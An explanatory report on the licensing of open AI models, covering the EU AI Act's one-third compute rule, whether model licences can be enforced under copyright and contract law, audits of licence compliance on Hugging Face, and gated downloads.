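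Thinking Machines openly did something technically similar. Its first model, Inkling, was trained in the final phase on data generated by other open models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*. Axios describes Inkling as built from scratch, which is accurate in that Thinking Machines did not start from anyone else's weights. Under ModelGo's non-commercial definition, Inkling could still count as a derivative of every model that supplied the data. If K2.5 came with terms as permissive as those of the earlier Kimi K2, Thinking Machines needed no special permission. This case differs from the accusation against Moonshot AI mainly in permission, and perhaps in scale.

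### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places responsibility for a modified general-purpose model on its "provider", without using the idea of a derivative. Someone who modifies a model can become the provider of the new version. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reserve this for modifications that significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). Their indicator of such a change is whether the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

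For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the line is:

10^25 / 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per weight for each token, a token being a word or part of one. Fine-tuning 70 billion weights on 10 million tokens therefore takes:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^7 ≈ 4 × 10^18

That is about 1/800,000 of the threshold. The modifier would need roughly 8 trillion tokens to cross it, which is closer to training a new model than to fine-tuning one. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifiers who become providers as exceptional, and according to the guidelines, few modifications may currently qualify.

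If the modifier does not know how much computing the original model took and cannot estimate it, the threshold drops to 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. For example, a company that trains a 70-billion-weight model without systemic risk on 100 billion tokens of Finnish uses about 4.2 × 10^22 operations. That makes it a provider if it cannot find or estimate the original figure. If the original developer has published a figure of 6 × 10^24, the threshold is 2 × 10^24 and the company is far below it.

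The Commission chose a relative threshold to treat large and small models alike, and it expects a modification of this size to change a model significantly. But smaller modifications can also do so. Removing a model's refusals can take very little training, and merging takes none, so the threshold does not cover the changes that matter most for misuse. The Commission calls the threshold indicative, which leaves it some room to treat a small but dangerous modification differently, and the guidelines do not bind the courts. Still, a hobbyist who reads the guidelines would reasonably conclude that publishing an uncensored fine-tune does not make them a provider.

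A student model trained from scratch on another model's outputs is not obviously a modification of that model. If the student is general enough, its developer would more naturally count as the provider of a new model. The Commission's usual indicator of generality is training that used more than 10^23 operations, combined with the ability to generate language, or to generate images or video from text.

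The one-third test applies only when someone other than the original developer modifies the model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that when the original developer fine-tunes its own model, the result remains the same model under the Act. In hosted fine-tuning, it can be unclear who is modifying the model. The guidelines suggest that control of the weights may be an important factor, so an insurer that orders a fine-tune from OpenAI might not count as the modifier, even if the job were very large.

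A modifier who counts as the new provider has to document only the modification. The required copyright policy and summary of training data cover only the data used for the modification. If the original was a model with systemic risk, the modified version counts as one too, and its new provider must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks.

### Which licences qualify for the open-source exemption

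Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. They do not have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, and a provider outside the EU does not need a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

A model qualifies only if its provider publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without payment. It may require people to give credit and to share derivatives on the same or comparable terms. The Commission's list of disqualifying terms includes non-commercial clauses, limits based on the number of users, and separate licences for commercial purposes.

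By these criteria, the FLUX licence fails because it is non-commercial, and Llama's fails because of its 700-million-user limit. Kimi K3's very probably fails too, because it requires larger sellers to make a separate agreement. Apache, MIT and OpenMDW should pass.

The status of RAIL licences is less certain. One passage of the guidelines allows almost no restrictions on use, but a later one accepts proportionate, non-discriminatory safety terms for uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A ban on building weapons would fit the later passage better than a long list of restrictions that also covers ordinary business uses. Developers may verify users' identities for safety, but may not unfairly exclude people because of their country of origin.

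The exemption is irrelevant to most modifiers because they never become providers. It could matter to the company that trained its model on Finnish. If the base model came with a non-commercial clause that the company must pass on, the company could not offer its own version on terms that qualify for the exemption.

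## Whether model licences can be enforced

A developer can define "derivative" as broadly as it likes, but the definition has an effect only if people comply voluntarily or a court would make them. Suppose Erik downloads Llama 4 from Meta, clicks to accept the licence, trains the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and uploads the result without Meta's terms. Farah downloads it from Erik's page and builds a product on it. To win a copyright case against either of them, Meta would have to establish five things:

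1. Copyright or a similar right covers the weights.
2. Erik or Farah did something with the weights that required Meta's permission.
3. The term they broke was a condition of that permission, and not merely a promise.
4. Meta can find them and sue them.
5. A court would order something that helps Meta.

Meta would lose its copyright claim if it failed on any one of these points. If it had an 80% chance on each of the five and they were independent, its chance of winning would be 0.8^5, or about 33%. The 80% is invented to illustrate how a case can be weak even when each point is likely to succeed. Meta could also sue for breach of contract, which does not depend on copyright, but only against someone who had agreed to its terms.

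The most detailed argument against the licensor is Henderson and Lemley's *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024). As of December 2024, they knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its terms on responsible use. Their analysis therefore relies on cases about ordinary software, games and websites, nearly all of them American.

### Copyright in numbers that a program chose

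Copyright protects the work of human authors. The US Copyright Office asks whether a person had "creative control" over a work and "actually formed" its traditional elements. It compares someone who prompts an image generator to a client instructing an artist, and does not treat the client as the author. Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning applies to training. The developer chooses the data and the method, but a program calculates the model's billions of weights. US copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are arguably a procedure for turning an input into an output.

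Michael Dolan, who runs legal programmes at the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, similarly says in TechTarget's *A legal minefield* that a weights file is "basically data at that point" and contains no copyrightable works. The foundation promotes a licence designed to address this problem, so Dolan has an interest in casting doubt on whether copyright covers weights, but Henderson and Lemley reached much the same conclusion independently of that licence.

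A developer's best reply is that copyright already protects files no human can read. In *Apple v Franklin* (1983), a US appeals court held that copying a program's object code, the ones and zeros a computer runs, was infringement. Erik also copied a whole file, whereas many of the cases that denied protection to functional parts of software concerned people who copied one feature and wrote the rest themselves. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of code a programmer wrote, while weights have no human-written original. This seems right for pretraining. Later stages involve more human choice, because staff may write example answers by hand, but copyright in those examples would not automatically extend to the weights. A court would normally ask whether the model was substantially similar to the examples, and a file of numbers rarely would be.

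The developer could also claim copyright in its selection of training data. Since *Feist* (1991), US law has required some creativity in such a selection. Developers mostly collect and filter web pages automatically, often starting from the same public archive, so this claim is weak too. Copyright probably covers the software released alongside the weights, but a user can run Llama with someone else's program and so need not copy Meta's.

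Even if copyright protects the weights, not every variant requires permission. Erik and Farah both copied the whole model. The maker of an adapter copies the base model for training but shares none of its weights, so Meta would have a stronger claim over training the adapter than over sharing it. Distillation copies only outputs, and Henderson and Lemley conclude that developers own no copyright in those.

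### The rulings in London and Munich

In November 2025, two European courts ruled a week apart on what a model's weights contain, in cases brought by owners of training material. Getty Images, a photo agency, had sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, and GEMA, a German music rights society, had sued OpenAI in Munich over song lyrics.

Getty withdrew its claims about training after failing to show that any of it took place in the UK. The High Court therefore had to decide whether the finished model was an "infringing copy" of Getty's pictures. The judge ruled that it was not. Wiggin (2025), a law firm, quotes her finding that the weights are "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

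Two of the judge's other findings could help a developer enforce a licence. Latham & Watkins' *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025) reports her finding that an "article" in UK copyright law can be intangible, so the law on infringing copies can apply to a model file. According to Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, she also found that offering weights for download in the UK, where people then downloaded them, amounted to importing them. If a later court held that developers own copyright in their weights, an unapproved variant on a foreign website might count as an infringing import.

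The Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained the disputed lyrics, which were "reproducibly fixed in the models" in Taylor Wessing's (2025) translation. The plaintiffs needed no deceptive prompts to extract them. The court considered the details of how memorisation works irrelevant. The rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the London judge found that Stable Diffusion stored none of Getty's pictures, while the Munich court was considering lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce.

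Both rulings went to appeal. The London judge let Getty challenge her reading of "infringing copy", which she said had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025). Getty argues that a model can be an infringing copy even if it contains no actual copy. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* announced the Court of Appeal hearing in 2026. OpenAI's appeal is before Munich's higher regional court, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. The same Munich chamber has also ruled largely in GEMA's favour against Suno, the maker of a music generator. DATEV's *Urteil GEMA gegen SUNO* reports that the chamber again found copies in the model, in this case of the music of six songs.

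None of these rulings settles whether a developer owns its weights. If a model contains a song, the song still belongs to its writers, however much the developer spent on training. The Munich reasoning would help only a developer whose model had memorised text that the developer owned. Henderson and Lemley consider whether a company could deliberately make its model memorise some of the company's own writing and attach the licence to that. The company would then have to argue that models store copies, which developers deny when others sue them. OpenAI is denying it in its appeal, according to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026). A modifier could cite the London judge's description of weights as evidence that no human author made them, but she did not have to decide that question in Getty's case.

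### Trade secrets, database rights and OpenMDW

Trade secret law protects valuable information only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It could protect the weights of a closed model such as GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's servers, but it gives almost no protection to a company that has published its model's weights.

The European Union also has a database right, which protects a substantial investment in collecting, checking or presenting data and requires no creativity. A developer could cite its training costs as the investment, but model weights may not qualify as a database. The law defines a database as a collection of independent items that people can access individually, and a single weight has no useful meaning without the others. The London case gives no guidance on this, because Getty's database claim concerned its own collection and, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty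 Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, fell away with its claims about training. The United States has no separate database right.

A company that wants people to use its model freely can avoid these questions. The Linux Foundation (2026) released version 1.1 of OpenMDW on 28 May 2026 as a single licence for a model's weights, code, documentation and data. It grants permission under copyright, patent, database and trade secret law, so a recipient doesn't need to know which of these rights exist in the weights. But if a developer wants to restrict use and none of these rights exists, it can enforce the restriction only as a contract.

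OpenMDW gains this certainty by giving up control, so it would not have stopped Erik from removing the refusals. Nvidia plans to use OpenMDW for future releases in four model families, including Nemotron. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that he saw no compelling reason to prefer OpenMDW to Apache 2.0, which companies already understand. He also expects objections to a clause that ends the licence if a recipient joins a lawsuit claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright. Similar clauses in open-source licences usually cover only patents, and some programmers believe model developers trained on their code in breach of its licence.

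A developer that wants to restrict use could copy OpenMDW's drafting and grant permission under every right, subject to a list of forbidden uses. This would close some gaps if a court later recognised one of those rights, but a licence does not create a right by naming it.

### Conditions and promises

Even if a court accepted that copyright covers the weights, Meta would have to show under US law that Erik broke a condition of his permission. A condition limits the permission, as in "you may copy this file provided that you keep the notice". Someone who copies the file without the notice has no permission and infringes copyright. A promise, which lawyers call a covenant, is something the user agrees to do or avoid in return for permission. Breaking it is a breach of contract, but the copying may remain lawful.

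*Jacobsen v Katzer* (2008) is the leading American case for licensors. Robert Jacobsen ran a project that gave away software for model railways under an open-source licence, which required anyone who shared a changed version to keep the authors' notices and identify the changes. Matthew Katzer's company used some of the files without doing so. A federal appeals court held that such terms were "enforceable copyright conditions", as Henderson and Lemley quote it, so Jacobsen could sue for infringement. The facts are close to those of a typical breach of a model licence, in which someone modifies a free download and removes the notices. The important difference is that human programmers wrote Jacobsen's files.

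In *MDY v Blizzard* (2010), the court held that breaching a licence infringes copyright only if the breach relates to something copyright reserves to the owner, such as copying or adapting the work. Blizzard had banned programs that play its game World of Warcraft automatically. The court treated the ban as a contractual promise because using such a program does not in itself copy the game.

These cases suggest the following readings of model licences. The readings assume that copyright covers the weights, and a licence's exact wording could change any of them.

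| Term | Reserved act it relates to | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the licence and notices when sharing | distributing copies | condition |
| Start a variant's name with "Llama" | distributing adaptations | probably a condition |
| Do not remove safeguards | adapting | could be either |
| Do not use the model for weapons or surveillance | none directly | probably a promise |
| Sign an agreement before selling access | none clearly, if the weights stay on the host's servers | could be either |

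The notice is the easiest of these terms to enforce, but it does the least for safety. The ban on removing safeguards is easier to enforce than the ban on weapons because it limits how people may adapt the model. But Meta put its ban in a policy listing things users must not do, which reads more like a set of promises than conditions on the licence. A developer could improve its chances of enforcing the ban by stating that permission to copy the model ends as soon as someone removes the safeguards. The FLUX licence similarly ends automatically on any breach.

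### People who never agreed

The obvious alternative is a contract claim, which doesn't require copyright in the weights. Most US courts will find a contract if a website gave reasonable notice of its terms, and Erik clicked to accept Meta's. Farah is in a different position because Erik's page showed her no terms. A contract binds only the people who made it, whereas copyright applies to anyone who copies the work, so the doubt about copyright matters a great deal for variants, which often pass through several hands.

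Recipients like Farah are common. Henderson and Lemley report that people regularly re-upload models with the licence changed or missing, and they found Stable Diffusion on a third-party site that displayed no terms. A pass-through clause makes Erik liable for leaving out Meta's terms, but it doesn't bind Farah to them. Granting permission directly to every recipient doesn't help Meta much either, because if no right covers the weights, Farah never needed the permission and can ignore its conditions. Meta's position improves if Erik's page displays the licence prominently, since Farah might then have accepted the terms by downloading, so its case would be weakest against the modifiers who had tried hardest to hide where their models came from.

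In the United States, federal copyright law is a further obstacle because it overrides, or preempts, state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Without this rule, a company could use a standard contract to obtain protection that Congress had refused. Courts disagree about how broadly the rule applies. In *ProCD v Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court held that an ordinary contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright, and many courts still follow that decision. Henderson and Lemley see a recent shift towards preemption in the federal circuits that include New York and Ohio, and perhaps in the one that includes California.

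If Henderson and Lemley are right, copyright and contract law suit different licence terms. A ban on copying or adapting the weights fits copyright well, but as a contract term it risks preemption because it resembles copyright. A ban on using the model for weapons fits copyright poorly and works better as a contract term. They accept that courts might enforce a narrow set of responsible-use terms as contracts. A developer could therefore bring both copyright and contract claims in one lawsuit and hope that one succeeds where the other fails, at least against people who accepted the terms.

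Henderson and Lemley are more doubtful about terms that protect the developer from competitors. In *Lasercomb v Reynolds* (1990), an appeals court refused to enforce a copyright because the owner's licence barred customers from competing for 99 years. Meta's old ban on using Llama 2 to improve rival language models could have faced the same objection. Courts might be more willing to enforce the $20 million clauses, which make hosts negotiate but do not forbid competing models.

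### Who a licensor can reach

Erik may use a pseudonym, live in a country where Meta would struggle to sue, and have few assets. Henderson and Lemley do not think cost explains why developers have not sued, since some developers are among the world's largest companies. They point to people who used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of others without consent, which its licence forbids. No developer sued over these images, although the cases would have been ideal tests.

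Cost probably deserves more weight as an explanation for the absence of lawsuits. A case against a hobbyist would cost a developer far more than it could recover, and if the developer lost, every other modifier would learn that the licence was unenforceable. A developer with a doubtful right may therefore benefit more from never testing it. The absence of lawsuits is consistent with a weak legal position, but it is also what one would expect if the position were merely uncertain.

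Model licences are easier to enforce against hosts because hosts sell openly. Once a large host signs the separate agreement that Kimi K3's licence requires, Moonshot AI has a direct contract with a known company and doesn't need to prove that anyone noticed the terms on a download page. A host could refuse to sign if it believed the weights were free for anyone to use, but it would risk a profitable service on an untested legal theory.

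Other companies face pressure from their business partners. Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026), written for Canadian companies, reports that buyers and investors may now ask which open models a business uses and on what terms. Customers may also ask a supplier to warrant that it complies with the licences. If Farah's start-up does well, she will probably have to answer these questions, and an uncensored Llama of unknown origin would be awkward to explain. If she has given a customer such a warranty, she could owe them money even if Meta had no claim against her. A licence can therefore influence companies that expect scrutiny, even without a court ruling on it. Erik has no investors or customers, so he does not face this pressure.

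### What a court could order

The rules on damages also make licence terms that protect revenue easier to enforce than terms that protect the public. In a US copyright case, a court can order the infringer to stop and award damages, sometimes without proof of a particular loss. Contract damages, however, normally compensate the claimant for what it lost. Meta gives Llama away to nearly everyone, so it would struggle to show that it lost money because of Erik's variant. If someone used the variant to commit fraud, the loss would fall on the victim. Moonshot AI could more easily calculate its loss if a host sold Kimi K3 without an agreement, because it could claim the fee the host should have paid.

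A court order to stop is more relevant to safety than an award of damages, but its effect depends on the defendant. If a court ordered Erik to take down his upload, Farah would still have her copy. If it ordered a host to stop selling a variant, all the host's customers would lose access at once. The Munich court's order against OpenAI had force for a similar reason. It barred the company from storing the disputed lyrics on infrastructure in Germany, and a court can penalise a known company like OpenAI for disobeying.

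### Statutes in place of licences

Henderson and Lemley see some good in licences being unenforceable, because they object to terms that suppress competition or frighten researchers. Midjourney, which runs an image generator, once warned users who infringed someone's rights that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". At the time, researchers were testing whether such models reproduce copyrighted material, and Midjourney removed the threat after they complained. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid.

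A statute can apply to someone who has never seen a model's licence, and a public authority can enforce it. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to make sexual images of people without their consent. The city relied on California's law against unfair business practices and did not need to show that anyone had broken a developer's terms.

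A licensor could reply that statutes usually address harmful acts, while a licence can forbid users to remove a model's safeguards even if no harm has occurred yet. A developer can also write new terms for each release, whereas legislation takes years and applies only within the jurisdiction that passes it. These are fair reasons to have licences as well as statutes, but they depend on courts enforcing the licences.

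California's AI Transparency Act combines licence terms with statutory duties. It requires providers of certain AI systems to include a way of marking content as AI-generated, and to oblige licensees by contract to preserve it. A provider that learns a licensee has disabled this feature must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. Because the statute itself imposes the duty to stop, the state would not have to prove that copyright covers the weights. But the duty applies only to licensees, and Farah could argue that she never became one.

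## How often licence terms are followed

Courts have barely tested model licences, so their effect depends largely on whether people follow them voluntarily. People can break a licence in three ways. Suppose someone fine-tunes Llama and uploads the result. They might leave out Meta's notice, an omission anyone can find by checking the files. They might label the model Apache 2.0, which anyone who knows it came from Llama can see is wrong. Or they might use the model to run a power grid, which Meta forbids and which leaves no trace in the upload. Several large audits since 2025 have counted missing notices and wrong labels, but none measures forbidden uses.

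### Missing notices

Permissive licences such as MIT, Apache 2.0 and BSD allow almost anything, provided that the licence text and copyright notice stay with each copy, which takes almost no effort. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked whether people comply. They started with the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025 and kept those that had at least one "like", declared their training data, and were in use by a program on GitHub. Of these, 4,077 carried one of the three licences, and the researchers searched their files for the licence text and a notice naming the copyright owner.

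Only 132 models (3.2%) had both the licence text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of GitHub programs under the same three licences. A developer who publishes its own model without them breaks no licence, but anyone who redistributes the model then has no notice to pass on. They can find the text of Apache 2.0 elsewhere, but that text doesn't include the name of the developer to credit.

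Jewitt and colleagues then checked whether the programs that load the 132 properly documented models include the models' notices. The notice appeared in 121 of 2,104 cases (5.75%). The search required an exact match apart from punctuation and capitals, so it missed reworded credits. In a separate test on 1,089 repositories (project folders), the method for finding licence files missed every licence in 6.4% of them. The true rate may therefore be somewhat higher, though it is probably still low.

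The other 94% may not have broken a licence. A program that loads a model usually contains the model's name rather than its weights, which it downloads from Hugging Face when someone runs it. Permissive licences require the notice to accompany copies of the model, and the programmer may not have distributed any. Jewitt and colleagues treat the model as a component of the program and count the notice as lost.

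A re-uploaded variant is a clearer case because it contains the weights. The audit includes 11 permissively labelled items from Unsloth AI, which republishes other developers' models in smaller formats. None had the licence text or a copyright notice, but 11 items are too few to estimate a general rate.

### Wrong labels

The best-known figure on wrong labels comes from Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*. They collected data on 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models, then searched GitHub for Python programs that use any of the 9,112 models with more than 20 likes. By analysing the code, they confirmed that about 136,000 repositories load such a model rather than just mention it in a comment. They then used a rule book of permissions, duties and prohibitions to compare each model's licence with the program's. The two licences conflicted in 128,568 of 362,424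 links between a model and a program (35.5%), almost always because the program's licence dropped a restriction or duty in the model's licence.

| Model's licence | Program's licence | Conflicts | Share of conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-specific (Llama, RAIL and similar) | permissive | 109,214 | 84.9% |
| Non-commercial | permissive | 8,980 | 7.0% |
| Non-commercial, share-alike | permissive | 3,338 | 2.6% |
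| Permissive | public domain | 2,117 | 1.6% |
| Copyleft (GPL and similar) | permissive | 1,702 | 1.3% |
| Other combinations | | 3,217 | 2.5% |

The conflict rate depends heavily on how the rules treat AI-specific licences. Jewitt and colleagues read these licences as requiring a program to carry the model's terms even if the program's own code has a different licence. When they applied the European Commission's rules for software licences to the same links, the rate fell to 3.2%. Rules from an earlier academic study gave 1.1%. Without the conflicts that involve AI-specific licences, the rate under Jewitt and colleagues' own rules would be about 5%.

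Most of the 35.5% are therefore cases where a programmer publishes code under a permissive licence and the code loads a model such as Llama. The licence label is accurate for the programmer's own work. To run the program, a user normally still has to get Llama from a page that shows Meta's terms. The label can mislead people into thinking it covers the model too, and it is wrong if the weights come with the program. The audit does not separate these cases.

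*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, July 2026), the third audit by the same research group, traced 232,270 chains, each consisting of a dataset, a model trained on it and a program that loads the model. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. Among the 87,639 chains with a licence at every stage, 37.5% lost at least one type of licence along the chain. Permissive dataset licences were kept through to the program in 95.1% of cases. The rate was 4.7% for share-alike licences, which require derivatives to keep the same terms, and below 7% for every type of licence with substantial obligations.

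Jewitt and colleagues call these changes "license laundering", a term that implies intent, which licence labels cannot show. Their way of counting also gives a few popular datasets great weight. One Wikipedia dataset starts 4,849 of the chains. Of the datasets without a licence, the top tenth produced 89.5% of the cases in which a model acquired a licence that its data lacked. Correcting a few labels could therefore change the totals substantially. The sample covers only models with declared training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face. It is also disputed whether a dataset's licence binds a model trained on it, so a label lost at that step is weaker evidence of a breach than one lost between a model and its fine-tune.

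In *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 12,180 GitHub programs, 3,988 models and 708 datasets. They found a conflict in 52% of 68,778 chains, a higher rate than in the 2025 audit, but their rules are stricter. They count an MIT-licensed program that loads an Apache 2.0 model as a conflict because the two licences differ on patents and attribution. This combination makes up 15% of their conflicts between programs and models. They also count many cases in which one side has no licence. Few developers would recognise all of these as violations, so the 52% should not be read as a rate of rule-breaking.

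These figures mainly concern programs. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, compared models with the models built on them, which is closer to the question of unsanctioned variants. In their collection of 317,133 language models, 34.8% of the licence patterns (sequences of licences from parent to child) were incompatible. The most common problem was a parent with a non-commercial licence and a child with a licence that allows commercial use.

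More than half of the models had no licence label. Ajibode and colleagues trained a program to predict the missing labels from each model's tags and configuration file, and the incompatible share rose only to 36.8%. This is weak evidence that unlabelled models are no more likely to have incompatible licences, because the program was trained on labelled models and would tend to predict the same licensing patterns for unlabelled ones.

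### How licences change down a family tree

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg's study, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, gives the broadest view of what happens between a parent model and its variants. They downloaded the public data on 1.86 million Hugging Face models and linked each variant to the parent its uploader named. One family tree starts with a model from IBM's Granite family and has 146 descendants over five generations.

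Laufer and colleagues measured how similar related models are by comparing their descriptive data, such as licence, language and task, which they treated as a kind of DNA. They counted the terms in each model's description, gave rare terms more weight, and calculated a similarity score that is 0 when two models share no terms and rises as they share more. Models in the same family were much more alike than random pairs. Two fine-tunes of the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Random changes would normally produce the opposite result, so people who modify models must tend to make the same changes.

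The licence changed between parent and child in 14.98% of 320,065 model pairs. Laufer and colleagues counted the changes in each direction between common licences, then looked for the order of licences in which the most changes went from an earlier licence to a later one. The best order fits 84% of the changes, whereas random changes would fit about half. It starts with Google's Gemma licence and two Llama licences, and Apache 2.0, several Creative Commons licences and the GPL come later. Gemma's licence, which forbids sexual chatbots among other things, was most often replaced by Apache 2.0 or MIT, which forbid no uses.

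The 15% could overstate or understate violations. Some changes are legal, since a company may choose a new licence for a fine-tune of its own model, and Apache 2.0 allows modifiers to put their changes under other terms. But the average includes many permissive parents, whose licences give modifiers little reason to change them. More than 60% of the licences that uploaders declare are permissive. If 60% of the parents were permissive and none of their children changed the label, children of the remaining parents would have changed it in about 37% of cases. That assumption is extreme, but it illustrates how restricted models could be relabelled often even when the average is low.

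The drift runs counter to what original developers are doing. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that licences without use restrictions account for a shrinking share of downloads, and that licences with acceptable use policies have mostly replaced them. Because developers are adding restrictions to original models while some modifiers remove the licence label from derived ones, a wrong label now hides more restrictions than it used to.

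### What the audits leave out

StarCoder, a model that writes code, has an AI-specific licence that forbids certain uses. In the July 2026 audit, 314 of the 321 programs that load StarCoder and declare a licence had dropped its licence type. Whether a program kept the licence type does not establish whether it does something forbidden. The omission matters mainly because the program's users may never learn of the restrictions.

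The original developer seldom knows more than the auditors, because it cannot see how people use a downloaded model. Many popular models also have no restrictions to break. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 85.0% stated a licence, but only 21.2% referred to an acceptable use policy. Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the 500, but neither their model cards nor their licences mention it. Someone who modifies a Qwen model may break the policy without knowing it exists, and the Apache licence on most of these models appears to permit uses that the policy prohibits.

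The audits also cannot detect private variants or companies that sell access without the agreement that Kimi K3's licence requires. They examine only documents and labels, although they could also test whether published variants still refuse dangerous requests. Their counts leave out even Meta's naming rule, which a simple search could check for known Llama fine-tunes.

These methods also miss people who hide which model they started from. If someone removes Llama's refusals and uploads the result as an original work, it does not appear in Llama's family tree, so the published rates mostly describe people who were open about where their model came from. Finding the others requires technical comparison of the models.

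### Complaints and how they ended

Wang and colleagues tested their findings by reporting 60 conflicts to active, widely used projects. They chose cases that the developers could resolve by correcting or clarifying a licence. When the study appeared, 11 developers had confirmed the problem, and eight of them had fixed it. Nine had denied it and 40 had not answered.

One of the fixed cases was deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection, a model under Apache 2.0 whose training data came with a non-commercial licence. The developer of text2vec-base-chinese, another Apache model, confirmed that its licence conflicted with that of a dataset that requires credit, but had not changed it. The developer of HELMET, an MIT-licensed program that uses Llama 2, also confirmed a conflict but had not changed the licence. Wang and colleagues do not say why nine developers disagreed. They may have thought, reasonably,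 that a licence on their own code does not apply to the model it loads, though they also had an interest in making that argument. Of the 20 who answered, just over half accepted the complaint, although the researchers had picked cases they considered clear and fixable. It is therefore better to treat a conflict that a program flags as a question for the developer than as a proven violation.

A dispute over the dataset Books3 had more serious consequences. Jewitt and colleagues report that it contained 196,640 books from a pirate library and circulated under an MIT licence label that the books' owners had never agreed to. The Danish Rights Alliance, which represents copyright owners, forced its withdrawal in 2023. Anthropic, which Jewitt and colleagues name among the companies that trained on Books3, later faced a lawsuit from authors over pirated books. A US court accepted Anthropic's argument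 that training on the books was fair use, but rejected its argument that it could acquire and keep pirated copies. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the deal in July 2026. The case was about piracy, not the MIT label, but it shows that a licence label offers little protection if the person who attached it had no right to license the work.

### Ignorance, tools or indifference

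There is good evidence that many developers don't understand the terms. Wang and colleagues read 171 discussions about licences on model pages and found that 21.1% were requests for clarification, such as whether commercial use was allowed, compared with 3.6% in discussions about ordinary software. Only one of the 171 raised a conflict with another licence. Half were still open when the study ended, so even people who ask may not get an answer.

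Tools also seem to affect how completely licences are documented. On GitHub, a licence is usually a separate file distributed with the code. On Hugging Face, it is usually an entry in the model's description, which uploaders can fill in without supplying the licence text. This could explain much of the gap between 74.2% and 3.2% in complete documentation, since both groups used the same three licences. Tools may also help explain why fine-tunes of one parent resemble each other so closely. About 30% of the derivative models that Laufer and colleagues examined had descriptions containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically", and the same few training programs may have produced those descriptions.

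In the July 2026 audit, when a model had a copyleft licence, the program that loaded it had one too in 39.0% of cases, compared with 4.2% for AI-specific licences. Both types are restrictive, but programmers have decades of experience with copyleft and tools that warn them about it. The difference probably overstates the effect of those tools, because many programmers choose the GPL for their own code anyway, while hardly anyone would put a program under the Llama licence.

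Laufer and colleagues favour the explanation that developers loosen licence terms because pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of enforcement, rather than by mistake. The changes consistently remove restrictions, which supports this view, since random mistakes would add restrictions about as often as they removed them. But a habit of choosing Apache 2.0 without thinking would produce the same pattern. The 2025 audit found that a different choice of licence would resolve 86.4% of the conflicts between models and programs. This suggests that few developers had a strong reason to break the terms, and that few cared enough to check. The audits can't distinguish carelessness from deliberate violation, because both result in the same licence label.

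The evidence is mixed on whether well-known companies are more careful about licence terms. In Wang and colleagues' sample, companies were more likely than individuals to state a licence. Companies had 509 models under Apache 2.0 and 339 with no licence, while individuals had 816 and 902. But in the February 2026 audit, only 7 of 462 permissively labelled models and datasets from 15 prominent organisations (1.5%) had both the licence text and a copyright notice, a lower rate than for all the permissively labelled models. None of Google's 116 items or Meta's 133 had both.

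Most of these items are the organisations' own work, so the figures measure how carefully companies document what they own. They are weak evidence of whether companies follow other developers' licences, and none of the audits compares companies with hobbyists on that point. Large companies may well comply more when they sell a product built on someone else's model, because customers and investors ask about it, but the audits provide no evidence of this.

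## Gated access and removal on model hubs

On Hugging Face, a model's author decides whether to gate downloads and whom to admit. The hub handles moderation, which happens after a model is uploaded. Because whoever uploads a variant controls its gate, a developer that objects to someone else's upload has to ask the hub to take it down.

### From request to download

A user who wants to fine-tune a gated Llama model from Hugging Face must first request access. According to Hugging Face's guide, *Gated models*, the user has to log in and make the request on the model's page in a browser, not from a script. Requesting access means agreeing to share a username and email address with the model's author. The author can also ask for the user's employer, country and purpose, or add a box for promising non-commercial use. The guide mentions no check on the answers.

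Approval for a gated model is automatic unless the author changes the setting, so users get the files as soon as they share their details. With manual approval, a request waits until the author accepts or rejects it. Authors can also use a program to accept or reject requests, for example after a user pays or fills out a form on another site. Meta did this when it released Llama 2, sending applicants to its own website. A rejected user cannot apply again unless the author resets the request.

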